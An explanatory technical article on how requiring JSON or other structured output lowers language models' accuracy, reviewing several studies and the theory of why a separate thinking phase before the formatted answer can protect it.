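# Extended thinking before structured output: how a separate reasoning phase protects accuracy

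## Structured output, thinking models and the accuracy cost of a format

Structured output is a language model's answer in a required machine-readable or marked-up format, such as JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Freeform output is an answer with no requested or enforced format. Developers want structured output when a program will read the answer, and Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call it the default interface between models and software. But given the same problems, many models solve fewer when they must answer in JSON than when they may answer in prose. One possible remedy is extended thinking, in which a model works through the problem in free text before writing the formatted answer, all in a single generation.

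### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. At each step the model takes in everything written so far, the prompt and its own output alike, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt q and an output of n tokens, the probability of the whole output is the product of the steps:

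p(x₁, …, xₙ | q) = p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each token depends on the tokens before it, so the order of the parts in a format matters. If the answer comes before the explanation, the model has to produce the answer before writing any working, and the explanation can only justify an answer already given. Developers can cause this by accident. According to Anthropic's guide *Structured outputs*, the model outputs required fields before optional ones, so a developer who lists an optional explanation above a required answer will get the answer first.

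The model also cannot erase what it has written. If it notices a mistake in freeform prose, it can add "wait, that should be 2.25" and continue, but a field meant for one number has no room for that correction.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A program can do little with a paragraph of prose. Suppose a firm wants software to file its sales enquiries. The software needs the sender's name, the address and the product, each in a place where it can find them. JSON, which OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes as one of the most common formats for passing data between applications, meets this need by attaching a field name to every value. The description of the fields, their types and their nesting is the schema. Here is a small one, with the two fields that Lee and colleagues required for mathematics problems:

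```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "answer": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema calls for two pieces of text and forbids any further field. If the question is how fast a train travels on average when it covers 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes, this output is valid:

```json
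{
  "reasoning": "2 h 15 min is 2.25 h, and 180 / 2.25 = 80.",
  "answer": "80 km/h"
}
```

The sentence "The train averages 80 km/h" would be just as correct, and a program expecting the schema would fail on it.

The simplest way to get such an output is with a format-requesting prompt, which describes the schema, shows a few examples, or does both. Models are trained on a lot of JSON and mostly comply, but nothing forces them to. Anthropic lists broken syntax, missing fields and values of the wrong type as the errors that occur without enforcement. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that a version of GPT-4o trained to follow complicated schemas matched them 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark. At that rate, a developer who processes ten thousand documents a day would have about seven hundred failures to handle.

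Constrained decoding removes most formatting errors. At each step, the software blocks every token the format doesn't allow. OpenAI illustrates this with a schema whose only field is a number named "value". An opening brace is allowed as the first token, but after `{"val` a second one would break the format, so the software sets its probability to zero. Constrained decoding raised the 93% to 100%. A looser setting, which OpenAI calls JSON mode, guarantees valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema.

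Enforcement checks only the form of the output. The schema above accepts both "80 km/h" and "90 km/h", and OpenAI warned developers in 2024 that a valid field could still contain a wrong step in a calculation.

Requesting a format and enforcing it are different operations, but they usually occur together. When a developer switches on enforcement for a Claude model, Anthropic's service also inserts an instruction that explains the expected format. Lee and colleagues left out the condition that enforced a format without mentioning it in the prompt, because the output was incoherent. A drop in accuracy under constrained decoding may therefore come from blocking tokens or from the accompanying request, and an experiment has to separate the two. Researchers who have tried disagree about the cause. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the request, while Verma (2026), in *Inference for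 Reasoning Models*, attributes it to the decoder.

### The thinking phase

A model with extended thinking first writes free text in which it can try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon approaches that fail. This is the thinking phase, and its tokens are called thinking tokens. The model ends the phase with a reserved end-of-thinking marker, and everything after the marker is the visible answer. When thinking is off, the whole output is the visible answer.

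The model generates text the same way before and after the marker, adding one token after another to the same text. The surrounding software uses the marker to separate the reasoning from the content. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, splits the output there into a reasoning field and a content field, as vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* explains. An application that needs JSON reads the content field and can ignore the reasoning.

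Write q for the question, f for the format request, r for the thinking and x for the visible answer. The two modes then look like this:

thinking off: draw x from p(x | q, f)

thinking on: draw r from p(r | q, f), then draw x from p(x | q, f, r)

With thinking on, the model finishes its reasoning before it writes the first brace, which is a reason to expect some protection. But f, the request for JSON, appears in both lines. It is in the prompt from the first thinking token onwards, so the reasoning r may differ from what it would have been without the request.

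Anthropic's *Extended thinking* uses the name only for an older arrangement in which the developer sets a budget of thinking tokens. Newer Claude models instead have "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how much to think and may skip the phase on an easy request. Lee and colleagues use "extended thinking" for any free-text phase of this kind, which is the more useful sense here. Forcing a Claude model to call a tool can also remove the thinking phase. Anthropic's *Thinking* notes that, on models that permit this, the response starts directly with the call. Since the arguments of a tool call are themselves structured output, a developer can lose the thinking phase when it might have helped.

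Measuring the effect of thinking requires turning it off and leaving everything else unchanged. Qwen3, a family of models with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a setting for this, but the newest commercial models often do not. Anthropic rejects requests to disable thinking on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI rejects a reasoning effort of "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both companies also withhold the raw thinking. Anthropic returns a summary or an empty field, and OpenAI hides the text. Anyone who wants to compare the two modes on one model and also read its thinking is therefore mostly limited to models with downloadable weights.

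Thinking tokens also usually share one output limit with the visible answer, and a long thinking phase can use all of it. OpenAI warns that a response may end before any visible text appears, and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start out. In an extreme case from Verma, the small model Qwen3-8B ran with thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens. It used all 256 on reasoning, never began an answer and scored 8.4%, a result that is due to the limit and is very little evidence of the model's ability. vLLM lets developers set a separate budget for thinking. When the thinking tokens reach it, the software inserts the end marker itself, which leaves the rest of the limit for the answer. Running out of tokens is somewhat worse with structured output, because an incomplete JSON object will not parse, while incomplete prose may still contain the right number.

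### The format tax

Lee and colleagues call the accuracy that a model loses to a format the format tax:

format tax = accuracy with freeform output − accuracy with structured output

A positive number means the format lowers accuracy, and a negative number means it raises accuracy. Everything else has to stay the same, including the model, questions, scoring and whether thinking is on.

In one test, Lee and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with thinking off on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model answered 84.4% correctly in freeform output. When they gave it a prompt with a JSON schema and two examples, without enforcing the format, accuracy fell to 79.1%. The format tax is therefore 5.3 percentage points, or about 26 problems. They counted a correct answer as correct even when the JSON around it was invalid, so broken syntax does not explain the gap.

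The 5.3-point loss is a rough figure because the model answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling, and because the loss varies with the wording of the prompt. The same model lost 6.4 points when the prompt contained the schema without the examples, and 8.8 points when it contained only the examples.

The tax is also a net figure. Some questions are flips, meaning the model answers them correctly in freeform output but wrongly in structured output, and others are gains, where the reverse happens. The tax is the number of flips minus the number of gains, divided by the number of questions. A loss of 26 problems could consist of 26 flips and no gains, or of 60 flips and 34 gains. A tax near zero can also include many flips if there are about as many gains.

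Thinking improves freeform answers too, so a model's JSON score with thinking on should be compared with its freeform score with thinking on. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, that freeform score is 93.7%. Using the earlier 84.4% baseline would make almost any thinking model appear to lose no accuracy to the format, even if it had only improved at mathematics.

The accuracy loss varies widely between models, so the 5.3-point figure doesn't apply to all of them. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) found no real loss when Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered hard mathematics problems in JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points on the same problems, largely because it ran out of tokens.

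For the models that do lose accuracy when they answer in a required format, we need to know whether a thinking phase removes the loss and whether the thinking itself stays the same when the prompt specifies a format. The answers may differ. A model might recover all its accuracy and still use part of the thinking phase to draft JSON. It might also reason exactly as it would for a freeform answer, and then put the wrong number in the field.

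## How a format request lowers accuracy without a thinking phase

Researchers began to measure the format tax systematically in 2024, on models that had no thinking phase. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had five models answer the same problems in prose, JSON, XML and YAML. The structured outputs had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. Three of the tasks take several steps: GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of four names; and Shuffled Objects, in which it works out who holds what after a series of swaps. Tam and colleagues averaged the results over nine versions of each prompt to even out the effect of wording.

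LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from Meta, solved 74.7% of the GSM8K problems in prose and 48.9% in JSON. On Last Letter, its accuracy fell from 70.1% in prose to 28.0% in JSON. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, scored about 89% on GSM8K in either format, and its Last Letter accuracy rose from 65.4% in prose to 77.0% in JSON. On a medical task, where the model picks one of 49 diseases from a patient's profile, all five models were more accurate in JSON than in prose.

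The lowest scores came from JSON mode, where GPT-3.5 Turbo got less than 2% on Last Letter. Tam and colleagues found that every one of its responses put the answer before the reasoning. Broken syntax explains some of the other losses. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on GSM8K when the prompt specified a JSON schema, but 60% of that JSON failed to parse, and its score varied widely with the prompt's wording.

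### The dispute over the prompts

In November 2024, Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells software for structured generation. Kurt mainly objected that the prompts were unequal. One JSON-mode prompt for LLaMA-3-8B on Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool" but did not name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a new prompt that showed the two fields and a worked example, then reran the three reasoning tasks on the same model. Structured output scored slightly higher than unstructured output on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects.

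For GSM8K and Last Letter, Kurt used a prompt that requested JSON in both conditions, and the "unstructured" runs differed only in not enforcing it. The figures are therefore good evidence that enforcement did not lower LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on these tasks, but they are little evidence of whether requesting JSON had already lowered it.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed the problem and repeated the work with a prose format in the unstructured condition, keeping the rest of the wording as similar as possible. Kurt's conclusion held for LLaMA-3-8B, with JSON level on GSM8K, four points ahead on Last Letter and one point ahead on Shuffled Objects. GPT-4o-mini did about equally well in both formats on GSM8K and Last Letter, but on Shuffled Objects it scored 95.1% in prose and 89.8% with an enforced JSON schema. With three worked examples in each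 prompt, the gap widened, with scores of 92.7% in prose and 65.9% with the schema.

Kurt was right that bad prompts caused much of the original loss in accuracy, but Castillo's results suggest that some combinations of model and task lose accuracy even with good prompts.

### Separating the request from its enforcement

Lee and colleagues designed their experiments to measure the two drops in performance separately. They tested six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and four commercial ones. Besides MATH-500, the tasks were GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each), ZebraLogic (500 puzzles in which the solver uses a list of clues to match people to attributes) and WritingBench (500 open-ended writing tasks). The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

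For each format, the prompt contained a formal description of the structure, two worked examples, or both. Lee and colleagues ran each of the three prompts with and without enforcement, wherever the provider allowed this. Comparing freeform output with the unenforced runs shows how much the format request lowers accuracy. Comparing the unenforced runs with the enforced ones, which had identical prompts, shows how much blocking tokens lowers it.

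The table shows the format tax with thinking off, in percentage points, averaged over the three reasoning tasks and all available formats. Negative figures are improvements.

| Model | Freeform accuracy (%) | Tax when requested | Tax when requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
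| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Nemotron3-Nano | 56.2 | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | −2.5 | 15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | −2.5 | −4.3 (JSON only) |

The first six rows are the open-weight models, and all of them lost accuracy on average. To check whether these losses were more than noise, Lee and colleagues used McNemar's test, which takes only the questions where two conditions disagree and tests whether flips and gains are too unequal to be chance. Across 144 combinations of open-weight model, task, format and enforcement, 76 showed a significant difference, and 72 of those were losses. The losses were most consistent on MATH-500, where they were significant in 40 of 48 combinations. On GPQA-Diamond, only 7 of 48 combinations showed a significant difference, though a loss of a few points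 is hard to detect with 198 questions.

Lee and colleagues then looked at where the loss came from, using the prompt that contained both the description and the examples. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of those 39, the effect appeared when the model was only asked for the format. Enforcing the format contributed in 15 and was the only cause in three. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and enforcement lowered it by a further 1.6.

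Producing valid syntax more often did not improve accuracy. Across all the open-weight runs, enforcing the format raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Freeform output was 61.5% accurate.

The average hides some cases in which enforcement matters a good deal. On MATH-500, the six open-weight models lost a mean of 6.6 points when asked for JSON and about 11 when the software also enforced the format. SmolLM3-3B's loss rose from 11.9 points to 22.8. The decoder therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the loss in the most widely used format, on the task with the clearest losses, so Verma's explanation, which attributes the loss to the decoder, remains plausible for some settings.

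Scoring errors can also create an apparent loss of accuracy where none exists. Lee and colleagues first marked MATH-500 using fixed rules for extracting and comparing answers, which rejected "10%" when the answer key had "10". Such mistakes were more common in structured output than in prose. When they used a language model to judge whether two answers were mathematically equivalent, the average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so marking errors accounted for about a third of the apparent loss. Kurt had earlier found that measured accuracy also depended on the scoring method in data from Tam and colleagues. On one set of prose responses from LLaMA-3-8B, accuracy was 35% when scored with a strict text pattern, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku as the marker, and 61% with a few looser patterns.

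A format request can also lower quality on tasks with no single right answer. On WritingBench, asking Qwen3-32B for LaTeX lowered its quality score by 6.8 points. The markup itself might have lowered the score, so Lee and colleagues also had the text judged with the LaTeX removed, and the loss was 7.8 points.

### Shorter working and changed answers

A request for JSON can make a model worse at algebra even when nothing restricts which tokens it can generate. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a change in how much working the model writes. They compared about 110,000 pairs of outputs, each containing a freeform and a structured answer to the same question. The structured output was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

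With thinking off, the model has to do all its working in the visible answer. To find the speed of a train that covers 180 km in 2 hours 15 minutes, a model writing prose might convert the time to 2.25 hours, divide, and multiply back to check. In a field named "reasoning", it may write only one line. That is enough for this problem, but in a competition problem the answer could depend on a step the model left out.

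The pattern of flips fits this account. Of the questions the models got right in freeform output, they got 24.1% wrong when the prompt requested a format, and 25.9% wrong when the software also enforced it. The flip rate was lowest when the two outputs were about the same length, and exceeded 40% when the structured output was much shorter or much longer than the freeform one. This U-shaped pattern appeared with and without enforcement, and in each of the six models.

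Some of these flips are due to chance. A model that answers the same question twice in prose will sometimes get it right once and wrong once, and Lee and colleagues' data don't show how often that happens. If freeform accuracy was 61.5% and 24.1% of those correct answers became wrong, the models lost nearly 15 points. Their accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so wrong answers that became right must have made up roughly 10. Much of the flipping is therefore probably ordinary variation from one sample to the next.

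The U-shaped curve would look somewhat like this even if length had no effect on accuracy. An output can only become drastically shorter if the freeform version was long, and long answers tend to come from hard questions, where models are less reliable anyway.

A few cases link accuracy more directly to how much working the model wrote. When the software forced GPT-5.4 nano to use XML, the model's MATH-500 outputs shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and its accuracy dropped by 59 points. Instead of an answer, it sometimes wrote a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Nemotron3-Nano showed the reverse with one of the ZebraLogic prompts. Its freeform answers were very short, with a median of 160 tokens, but it wrote more than 2,000 tokens when it had an XML reasoning section to fill, and its accuracy rose.

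The order of a model's reasoning can matter as much as its length. In freeform output, Nemotron3-Nano tended to start a logic puzzle by drawing a table and filling it in before going through the clues, and early mistakes then led to others. The JSON format had no place for a table, so the model reasoned in sequence and solved more puzzles. A format request seems to change how the model reasons, usually for the worse on these tasks but occasionally for the better.

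### The size of the schema

Fan tested four commercial models on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset, using a much larger schema than Lee and colleagues' two fields. Nothing enforced the format in these comparisons, so they measure only the effect of requesting it. The full JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long. It required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, warn of pitfalls, verify each step and describe an alternative method, all before the final answer.

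A model could do badly under such a prompt because of the JSON or because of the extra content the prompt requires. To separate the two effects, Fan wrote a prose prompt that required the same content under plain headings. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a one-line instruction to think step by step, 80.7% with the long prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt. The extra content therefore lowered accuracy by 8 points, and putting it in JSON lowered it by another 28. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3% with the same three prompts. XML lowered both models' accuracy about as much as JSON did.

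Fan also varied the schema in four sizes, in a separate set of runs. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Prompt | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, step by step | 86.0 | 56.3 | 59.0 |
| JSON with an answer only | 89.7 | 17.0 | 53.7 |
| JSON with reasoning and answer | 90.3 | 58.7 | 58.3 |
| JSON with approach, list of steps and answer | 86.0 | 54.3 | 47.1 |
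| Full JSON schema | 55.3 | 42.3 | 36.3 |

With two fields, all three models lost little or no accuracy. The losses grew with the size of the schema, but Fan's larger schemas are longer and more deeply nested and have more fields, so the experiment can't show which of these causes the losses.

The answer-only schema leaves no room for working, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 17% with it. Adding a single reasoning field brought it back up to 58.7%. Haiku kept its accuracy without such a field, which is odd for competition mathematics. Since nothing enforced the format, Haiku may have written its working outside the JSON object, but Fan does not say. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to respond with a tool call had an even stronger effect than the answer-only schema had on GPT-4o. The model wrote the call's arguments without any working first and solved 10% of the problems.

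A large schema also uses up tokens. In the main experiment the models could write at most 2,048, and Haiku hit that limit on 49 of its 100 responses to the full JSON prompt. It got 45 of those 49 wrong, which is nearly all of its errors. Fan then raised the limit:

| Prompt and token limit | Haiku's accuracy (%) | Responses cut short (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, 2,048 | 88.7 | 0 |
| Full JSON schema, 2,048 | 52.5 | 49 |
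| Full JSON schema, 4,096 | 81.7 | 9 |
| Full JSON schema, 8,192 | 84.0 | 2 |

Most of Haiku's loss in accuracy came from running out of space for its response. Fan ran the comparison with the long prose prompt at the lower output limit, so the 28-point difference must largely reflect the length of the JSON rather than the difficulty of writing it. Among 35 problems that Haiku solved in prose but not in JSON, Fan attributed 20 failures to omitted reasoning, but some of that reasoning may have been missing because the response ended too soon.

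GPT-4o-mini never reached the token limit, and with four times as many tokens available it scored 36% instead of 34%. Its responses to the full schema were slightly longer than its prose answers, at 852 tokens against 752, so compression in Lee and colleagues' sense cannot be the whole explanation either. Fan hypothesizes that tracking brackets, quotation marks and field order competes with the mathematics for a limited capacity. A simpler possibility is that the model used many of the 852 tokens to restate the problem and list its units, which left fewer for solving it. The prose control counts against this as a full explanation, since including the same extra steps in prose lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 9 points, while including them in JSON lowered it by 28. But Fan does not report how the tokens were divided among the fields, and no one can observe "capacity" directly in a closed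 model.

The effect also depends on the subject. On multiple-choice questions in law, a JSON prompt that made Haiku analyse each option raised its accuracy by 15 points. In physics, where the model has to derive a solution step by step, a similar prompt lowered accuracy by 13 points.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 in two studies

The two 2026 studies seem at first to contradict each other about Haiku. Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from structured output. On MATH-500, Haiku scored 91.8% in freeform output, about one point higher when asked for JSON, and three points higher when JSON was compulsory. Fan found a 36-point loss on problems from the same source.

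The two studies differ in their schemas and token limits. Lee and colleagues required only a reasoning field and an answer field. When Fan used the same two fields, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in prose, so the studies agree on this point. Lee and colleagues also allowed 8,192 tokens, and at that limit Haiku reached 84.0% even with Fan's full schema. Either a smaller schema or a higher limit removes most of the 36-point gap.

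A gap of 4.7 points remains with the full schema and a high token limit. The JSON score has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so the remaining gap is probably real but could be quite small. Fan's problems were also harder on average, since they all came from the top difficulty level. A developer who asks Haiku for two fields can expect no loss, while one who combines a long nested schema with a low token limit could easily see a result like Fan's.

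### Where the tax is small or absent

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, offer the strongest evidence that the problem has been exaggerated. They had GPT-4o answer eight sets of problems in prose, JSON, XML and YAML, with several versions of the instructions. They found no causal effect of format on accuracy in 43 of 48 scenarios.

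The 48 scenarios are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each judged at both the 5% and 10% significance levels. At 5%, the format had a statistically significant effect in two of the 24. JSON lowered accuracy on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML raised it on Last Letter from 94.0% to 97.7%. If formats made no difference, 24 such tests would still produce about one false alarm on average, so two significant results are weak evidence that format matters.

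Some of these datasets were unlikely to reveal a loss of accuracy. GPT-4o got about 95% right on GSM8K and 99% on Shuffled Objects, so few of the questions were hard enough to cause mistakes. On one set of yes-or-no questions about credit decisions it scored 48%, about chance, so there was little successful reasoning to disrupt. Another set had only 40 questions, and a change from 25% to 33% under JSON was not statistically significant. The result is still informative because Fan also found no loss for GPT-4o with the same format Yuan and colleagues used, a reasoning field and an answer field, on problems it got right little more than half the time.

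Other models in the study fared worse. GPT-4.1 fell from 98.5% to 85.9% on Shuffled Objects when asked for JSON. The study also tested four small models on GSM8K in three formats and found lower accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 84.1% to 60.3% in JSON, even when only questions with valid output were counted. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, showed no effect.

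The commercial models in Lee and colleagues' table show the same pattern. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, lost 5.2 points when asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast lost nothing on average, and GPT-5.4 nano and Grok improved on the logic puzzles. Lee and colleagues read 100 of the puzzles that each of these two models solved only in structured form. Most of the freeform failures were real reasoning errors, so the improvement did not come from how the answers were graded.

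Fan doubts that the newest models are immune to this loss, and suspects that the tests have been too easy for them. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 problems from AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, in prose and 91.0% in JSON. It missed ten problems in JSON that it had solved in prose, and solved three that it had missed, which suggests a real loss but could be chance. A 4-point loss on GPQA-Diamond was no more conclusive. The combined result is statistically significant, but Fan decided to combine the two sets after seeing the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Fan's main example of a model that loses nothing, first scored 93% with the full schema. When Fan repeated that condition later, it scored 60% and 63%, while its results with the other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. Whatever the reason, it is hard to be confident that Sonnet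 can handle a large schema without losing accuracy.

If some commercial models do keep their accuracy when asked for a format, training is a plausible reason, though the companies don't publish enough to confirm it. Results from GPT-5.4 nano offer weak evidence. With enforced JSON, it did slightly better than in freeform output on MATH-500 and ZebraLogic, and only 2 points worse on GPQA-Diamond. With enforced XML, it wrote placeholders instead of solutions. On one XML prompt given to both models, it scored 29.5%, while the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues think GPT-5.4 nano's training in structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

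## Why reasoning before the format can protect the answer

When a format request lowers accuracy, much of the loss seems to come from the model shortening or reordering its reasoning. A separate thinking phase lets the model reason where the format doesn't apply. But the model reads the format request before it starts thinking, so the protection depends on how the request affects that thinking.

### Two draws instead of one

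With thinking off, the model draws the visible answer x from p(x | q, f), where q is the question and f is the format request. With thinking on, it first draws the thinking r, then draws x from p(x | r, q, f). The only addition is r, so any protection has to come from it.

Adding up over every trace the model might write gives its accuracy with thinking on:

P(correct | q, f) = Σᵣ p(r | q, f) × P(correct | r, q, f)

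The first factor is the chance that the model writes a particular trace, and the second is the chance that this trace leads to the right answer. A format request can lower accuracy by changing either one.

A schema with a reasoning field gives almost the same two steps. The model draws the text in that field, w, from p(w | q, f) and then the answer, a, from p(a | w, q, f). The open-weight models still lost accuracy with schemas like this, so putting the reasoning before the answer can't by itself explain why thinking would help. Unlike r, which is ordinary text of any length, w sits inside a JSON string, where the model must escape every quotation mark and line break and tends to write less. Lee and colleagues argue that the format request matters less when the model writes its answer from a full trace.

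Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a sound trace leads to the right answer 98% of the time, and a faulty one 5% of the time. If 90% of the traces are sound, accuracy is 88.7%:

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.887

Now suppose the format request reduces the share of sound traces to 80%:

0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.794

Accuracy falls by 9.3 points, even though the model converts a finished trace into JSON as reliably as before. Thinking protects the answer only to the extent that the format request leaves r intact.

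The second factor can do just as much harm. If 90% of the traces stay sound but only 88% of the sound ones lead to the right answer in the right field, accuracy is 79.7%. Researchers can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model reasoned worse or reasoned well and then filled in the field wrongly. They have to compare the thinking with and without the format request. Lee and colleagues did this and report only small differences.

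### Delaying the mask does not remove the words

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, work with a stronger condition. Their method, In-Writing, lets a model reason freely and begins constrained decoding only when the model produces a chosen trigger token. With R for the reasoning and F for the format constraint, the condition is:

P(R | q, F) = P(R | q)

The constraint therefore does not affect which reasoning the model writes. In the invented example, the share of sound traces would stay at 90%.

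The capital F and the small f stand for different things. F is the mask, the decoder's list of blocked tokens, while f is the wording in the prompt. In ordinary constrained decoding the mask also covers the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues write its effect as:

P(R | q, F) = P(R | q) / Z if R fits the format, and 0 if it does not

Z rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A trace with one illegal quotation mark gets a probability of zero, even if its logic is perfect. If the software applies the mask only after the reasoning is complete, it excludes no trace, and the condition holds by construction.

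If the prompt asks for JSON, though, the model draws its reasoning from P(R | q, f), even if the mask is delayed. The decoder can't guarantee that this distribution equals P(R | q), so that has to be tested on the model.

*Thinking Before Constraining* covers both situations. In the main tests, the prompts asked for a prose ending such as "answer is:" and never mentioned JSON. The models decoded without random sampling, so the same prompt produced the same reasoning with In-Writing as without it, provided the mask didn't start too early. For a comparison with a rival method, Nguyen and colleagues added a sentence that asked for the final answer in JSON. Starting the mask late enough still kept the mask from changing the reasoning, but the added sentence could have changed it. A developer who describes a schema in the prompt is in this second situation.

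A later paper looks at what the mask does once the reasoning is finished. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, hold the prompt, the trace and the expected format fixed. At each step, the software removes the forbidden tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which is at most 1. Dividing by such a number can't make an allowed token less likely. For a correct answer y of T tokens, with Z₁ to Z_T as the sums along the way:

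P_masked(y | r, q, f) = P(y | r, q, f) / (Z₁ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(y | r, q, f)

If the mask starts after the thinking phase and allows the correct answer, it can't lower the chance of a correct answer for any trace, so it can't lower expected accuracy.

The proof assumes that an answer outside the required format is scored as wrong. Lee and colleagues also accepted right answers inside broken JSON, so a mask could block an output that would have earned a point. The extra loss they found under enforcement therefore doesn't contradict the proof. Their single-pass runs also masked the reasoning field, which the inequality doesn't cover. The effect of masking reasoning depends on whether the mask removes more bad traces than good ones, which nobody can generally know in advance.

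Nguyen and colleagues found that masking helped when the prompt and expected format stayed the same, and they attribute the gap between JSON and free reasoning to the prompt. Some of their masks also contained information about the answer, such as the rule that a Last Letter answer has exactly four letters, so the gains are not all due to better formatting. Their explanation is still consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that most of the loss comes from the request for a format.

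### What a fixed number of tokens cannot compute

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can't solve some problems when the output format leaves no room for intermediate steps.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. Theorists compare this process with a circuit, a network of simple gates through which bits flow in one direction. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates.

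TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when their size grows at most polynomially with the input length n. The circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, and all except NOT can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) describe such classes as problems that enough processors working in parallel could solve in constant time. They proved that a transformer's computation lies in TC⁰ if its numerical precision grows only logarithmically with n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the majority gates are necessary because a transformer averages over many positions in the text.

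Banerjee and colleagues apply this result to formatted output. Suppose the grammar, the formal rules for the output, allows only finitely many outputs, such as "yes" and "no". If the longest has N tokens, the model takes at most N steps. Each step corresponds to a circuit of constant depth C, and the mask only multiplies the result by a prepared list of zeros and ones. Stacking the N circuits gives a depth of N × C, which is still constant. The whole computation therefore stays in TC⁰, no matter how long the question is.

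One example is the problem of deciding whether a route leads from s to t in a network of one-way roads. The answer is a single token, "yes" or "no". This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL, which contains the problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. Most theorists believe that TC⁰ and NL are different. If they are, no transformer that is allowed to write only that token can solve the problem for networks of every size.

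Reasoning tokens remove this limit because each token becomes part of the input for the next. The layers can then build on earlier results, so the number of consecutive operations grows with the length of the reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, at one machine step per token. Banerjee and colleagues use the same construction with a grammar that requires reasoning before a valid answer. For any Turing machine, there is a transformer that records the machine's steps in its reasoning and then writes the result in the required format.

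According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer can't solve problems outside the complexity class TC⁰ if its reasoning grows only logarithmically with the input length. If the number of reasoning tokens grows polynomially, transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

### Why the theorem does not predict the format tax

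The limit on formatted output depends on several assumptions:

- The number of layers stays constant as the input grows.
- Numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input length.
- The model chooses each token deterministically, which Banerjee and colleagues assume for simplicity.
- The grammar covers everything the model writes and allows only finitely many outputs.

The road-network example also depends on TC⁰ and NL being different, which is unproven. As of August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta list as open even the broader question of whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time.

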